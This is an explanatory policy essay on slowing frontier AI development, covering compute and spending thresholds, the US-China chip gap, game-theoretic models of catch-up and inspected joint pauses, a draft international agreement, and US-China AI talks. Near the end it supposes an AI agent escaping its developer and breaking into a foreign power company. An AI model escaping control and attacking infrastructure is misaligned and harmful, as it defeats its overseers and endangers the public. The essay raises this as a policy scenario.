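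He is right about a threshold based only on computing power. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford, and the price falls as chips improve.

The complaint is much weaker against California's SB 27 and Anthropic's June framework, which also set financial thresholds, both at $1 billion a year in research spending. That is about 70 times the cost of that training run. A start-up that spends $50 million on research this year and doubles its budget annually would take more than four years to reach that level. Legislators would need to raise the threshold if ordinary companies began to spend that much.

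Companies just above the line could still suffer. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of revenue from a developer at the framework's other threshold, $500 million in AI revenue, but less than 0.1 percent from one that earns $24 billion. A research cap could also protect the leaders from challengers. Suppose an established developer has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 64 percent for capability research, while a challenger with 300 units and few customers uses 90 percent. The challenger then has 42 percent as much computing power for research as the leader. If both are capped at 15 percent, the challenger has only 30 percent as much, and it must find customers to use most of its chips. Giving every developer the same fixed allowance instead of the same percentage would avoid this but restrict the largest developers far more.

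Supporters of pacing can reply that Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic itself, and that the company has already adopted some of them on its own. This is only modest evidence of good faith, because a 14-day wait is a small burden for Anthropic. It is also hard to argue that the company has captured anyone so far, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for its proposals outside Anthropic.

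Some safety advocates also disliked the draft bill, but for a different reason than Sacks. They complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If the advocates were right, the bill would have helped established developers by restricting them too little. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from keeping competitors out or from leaving its own conduct unrestricted, so legislators should not let Anthropic decide the thresholds or the enforcement powers.

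A rule can also benefit the leading companies and still be worth having. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no third firm to exclude, yet pacing can raise both firms' expected profits by averting a catastrophe. Developers' support for a limit is therefore consistent with both self-interest and a real danger. One can tell whether a threshold serves safety or shields the leading companies from competition by checking which companies it covers and what it stops them from doing.

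## Rival states and agreements between them

A country can make up for a year of slower economic growth, but it might never recover from losing an AI race. If the United States slowed down for a year while China was six months behind, China would reach the most capable systems first and use them to build better ones. It would gain cyberweapons, military planning and cheap AI labour that the United States could not match, and it could use them before American developers caught up. The slowdown would also fail to prevent the dangerous systems, because China's government, which American voters cannot influence, would build them instead.

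This conclusion rests on three assumptions:

- The slowdown lasts longer than the lead.
- The follower can close the gap even when the leader has stopped producing new models to learn from.
- A lead of a few months gives a country power that its rival cannot later undo.

### The size of the American lead

China is much closer to the United States in models than in hardware.

| What is compared | Estimate for late 2026 |
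|---|---|
| Leading models | China a few months behind |
| All AI computing power | United States ahead by about 9 to 1 |
| Computing power of a leading developer | United States ahead by about 3.5 to 1 |
| Total computing power of chips produced | Nvidia ahead of Huawei by about 25 to 1 |
| Two of the largest AI data centres | Huawei's Horinger site at about 7 percent of Colossus 2 |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres | 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China |

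The first three rows come from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought. At the current trend, a six-month lead would be worth about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up with American models in 2025 and identified computing power as the more lasting American advantage. The predicted date was too early, but the forecast about computing power has held up.

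Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to compare Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site's computing power at the equivalent of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On that figure, Horinger would have the equivalent of about 100,000.

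Chips hold China back more than electricity does. The power figures, from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), differ by little more than two to one, although they include data centres that do no AI work. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's growing electricity supply could narrow the gap, but extra power is of limited use without chips to run on it. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), the source of the Nvidia comparison, attributes much of Huawei's difficulty to American export controls. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

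All these estimates are rough. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing power at about a million H100s in 2026, or ten times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

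### How fast a follower catches up

If China is six months behind, it might seem that the United States could stop for only six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why the real figure could be longer. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, for example by reading its papers, training on its models' answers or stealing its files. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so a follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches up after

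T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Here G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

Suppose a follower is 7 index points behind the leader and keeps pace by gaining 1.17 points a month, and then the leader stops advancing. If the follower's gains all come from its own research, it catches up in six months. If four fifths of them come from the leader, its own research adds 0.23 points a month (a), the leader's work adds 0.133 points a month for each point of the remaining gap (δ), and catching up takes 12 months.

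The 12-month catch-up is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated how much the follower must be learning from the leader if both figures are right, but nobody has measured that share. The newsletter essay *America First* also argues that pacing American developers would probably slow the development of open models from other countries, but it relies on one researcher's rough estimate.

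A leader can slow down for much longer than it can stop completely. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it uses at least as much computing power for research as its rival. The table applies that condition to several possible American advantages. It assumes the rival uses half its computing power for research and that both countries' researchers are equally good.

| American advantage in computing power | Smallest research share that keeps the lead |
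|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 5.6% |
| 3.5 to 1 | 14% |
| 1.7 to 1 | 29% |
| Equal | 50% |

A cap of 15 percent on research computing power would therefore preserve the lead at either of Parrack's ratios, though only barely at the ratio between leading developers. The lead would still shrink, leaving less time to react to a surprise.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks only how pacing would affect national security. He concludes that the United States can pace development without unacceptable risk to its security, because its main advantage is a lead of several years in computing power rather than a few months in research.

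He thinks a steadier pace might slow development only a little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months. This is the weakest part of his case, because it rests on one company's bad year and the cancelled release did not clearly slow OpenAI's development.

The argument from computing power is better. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a leading American developer with 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart can do research 1.9 times as fast. It can give up some of that speed and still keep pace. Computing power also runs AI workers. Suppose China has 1 unit and the United States has 9. If each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for other work and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American developers each had to match the Chinese research effort,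 the ratio would be 15 to 1.

Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take it overnight by copying or stealing models. In that case, a developer that races ahead with weak security is doing research for both countries. He cites a 2024 RAND report on how poorly prepared developers are for attacks by a state, and argues that pacing gives them time to improve. The extra time helps only if developers use it for security, and they could do some of this work without slowing down. In Gan's model, halving what the follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it only to 13.3.

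Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while American developers stay divided. The leading American developer has a 3.5 to 1 advantage over its Chinese counterpart. If that Chinese developer has 30 percent of its country's total, the American one has about as much computing power as all of China. Pooling would then wipe out the American advantage, and any strict cap on the American developer would let China do research faster. This is a serious problem if the cap stays fixed whatever China does, but a government could raise the cap in response. It would probably notice the pooling, since analysts can already estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images. Pooling would also have a drawback for China, because its companies could no longer use the pooled chips.

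Export controls could also fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at 10 to 1, close to Parrack's figure. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes the same essay as arguing that export policy could move the advantage anywhere between 30 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. At 1.7 to 1, the United States would lose its lead under a 15 percent cap. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

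US chip controls have mostly tightened so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 is still the best chip China may buy and that China has ordered few. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict rented computing power abroad as well. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants a domestic speed limit, describes a scenario in which China catches up by 2028 because of weak chip controls and copied models. Failed controls would hurt the United States even if it kept racing, but slowing down would give China more time to use the extra chips.

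The United States could still lose its lead by accident, perhaps because it cannot see China's unreleased models. It might regain the lead, because it would have more chips and could learn from China, while China would have nobody ahead to learn from. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly keeps working and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. However, Gan's follower does its own research only 13 percent as fast as the leader does at the same level of capability. If the leader had nine times the follower's computing power, the figure would be 33 percent, so a real recovery could be much harder.

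A foreign rival also changes which domestic rule is safest. In Gan's model, when the follower is free to race, a risk ceiling on the leader raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a waiting period raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. A rule that allots 5 percent of computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety lowers the chance to 41 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it cannot, the chance is 99 percent with no limit and 86 percent under the computing rule.

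### Inventing AI and using it

Being first to develop AI may matter less than using it widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, whether or not they had invented them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in important parts of chemistry, but the United States overtook other economies by using machine tools across many industries. Ding puts more emphasis on the supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local needs than on the number of brilliant inventors.

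Suppose one country has the best model, which raises output by 10 percent wherever organisations use it, but they use it in only a fifth of the economy. The total gain is 2 percent. A rival has a weaker model that raises output by 6 percent, but uses it in three fifths of the economy, so it gains 3.6 percent. A state that delegates widely to weaker models can therefore gain more than one with the best model, provided that errors do little damage or are easy to correct. If the weaker model's mistakes reduced the rival's output by 2 percent, its net gain would be about 1.6 percent, less than the first country's.

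Ding's argument makes it less likely that a lead of a few months would be decisive in the economy. It also supports Parrack's version of pacing, which slows research but not use. The argument does not clearly favour China, which Ding has found to be weaker at spreading technologies than its record of invention suggests, and which has fewer chips on which to run AI workers. It is less reassuring in areas such as hacking, where one success against the other side's best defence is enough. Ding's cases also unfolded over decades. If AI systems take over AI research, a country might turn a short lead into a large one before either economy has adapted.

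If a country's power comes from using AI widely, slower releases leave much of the pressure to delegate decisions to AI in place. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to that pressure. Everlyn and colleagues describe GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking Chinese releases. Firms and governments anywhere can use such models even if American developers stop releasing new ones, and nobody can recall the files. An American limit would slow the development of these models only to the extent that their makers depend on American progress. Open-weight models also help a country that falls behind, because its developers can study the leader's model directly.

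### When a joint pause can hold

A joint pause removes the fear of falling behind, but each country has to know that the other has stopped. Gan models the choice as a game and lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without inspection this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

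Now suppose inspectors may discover a secret programme, and the honest country then restarts its own, which leaves both with 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, so inspection can deter a government without being close to perfect. It gives much less protection against a government that cheats anyway, which would still succeed 68 percent of the time at that rate of discovery.

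Discovery is timely only if it comes before the cheating country has caught up. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster and leaves inspectors less time to find it. They then have to work harder to achieve the same 32 percent.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
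|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for inspection. The limit comes at month 18.9, even though neither country's models have improved. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, by comparison, proposes a five-year pause.

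Negotiators could make cooperation last longer in several ways. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to month 31.8, but doubling that cost prevents any agreement. If both countries must also do equal amounts of safety research and can check this, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. A two-month delay in restarting makes cooperation end earlier, at month 10.9. Gan's reasoning also implies that a joint cap on the growth of computing power would help, because that growth shortens the catch-up time.

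Similar rivals find it harder to agree. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless inspection became cheaper. American export controls might therefore help a joint pause last. But in this game, a rival that expects to lose a race has less to gain by cooperating. If the leader would win 55 percent rather than half of the control at stake, the limit falls to month 10.8.

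Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The benefits of a joint pause also depend on his assumptions. If the leader alone pauses for a year, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one lowers the chance to 7 percent. That result assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it cannot, the chance after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent.

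### Finding chips and checking research

The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

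The draft sets three levels for training runs:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Below 10²², developers could train freely.

The upper threshold would rule out another DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would track new ones from the factory and look for existing ones through company reports, intelligence, electricity use and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would pose little threat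 at first.

Better methods would gradually change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years, those 16 chips could match today's five-year run in just over two months. The draft therefore also restricts research into stronger general AI. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restriction is still the hardest part to verify, because people can come up with good ideas without a data centre.

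Open weights create another gap because the draft mainly controls training. It has to take effect before anyone publishes the weights of a model that is dangerous to run. After that, governments would have to police everyone who had downloaded the model, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They expect sanctions to deal with some violations, and would allow states to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed. They concede that political support does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports how it is used, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.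 The hardware's reports could reduce the need for inspectors inside data centres, but only if owners could not tamper with it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, using nearly identical words, which are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

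The US-China alert channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American developer and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. The channel would not reveal a secret programme, because a government that was cheating would not report itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the governments had still not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The dialogue should also cover ways of testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development.

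China says it favours cooperation on AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither aim requires slower development, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. At the same summit President Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the leaders did agree that people should take part in major military decisions.

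The new American chip restrictions could make further agreement harder. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count them among the main threats to the improved relationship. The United States may have to choose between controls that protect its lead and the goodwill that inspections would require. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures now. The two countries could begin that work without promising a slowdown, and in Gan's model, whether an agreement is possible can depend on the cost of inspection.
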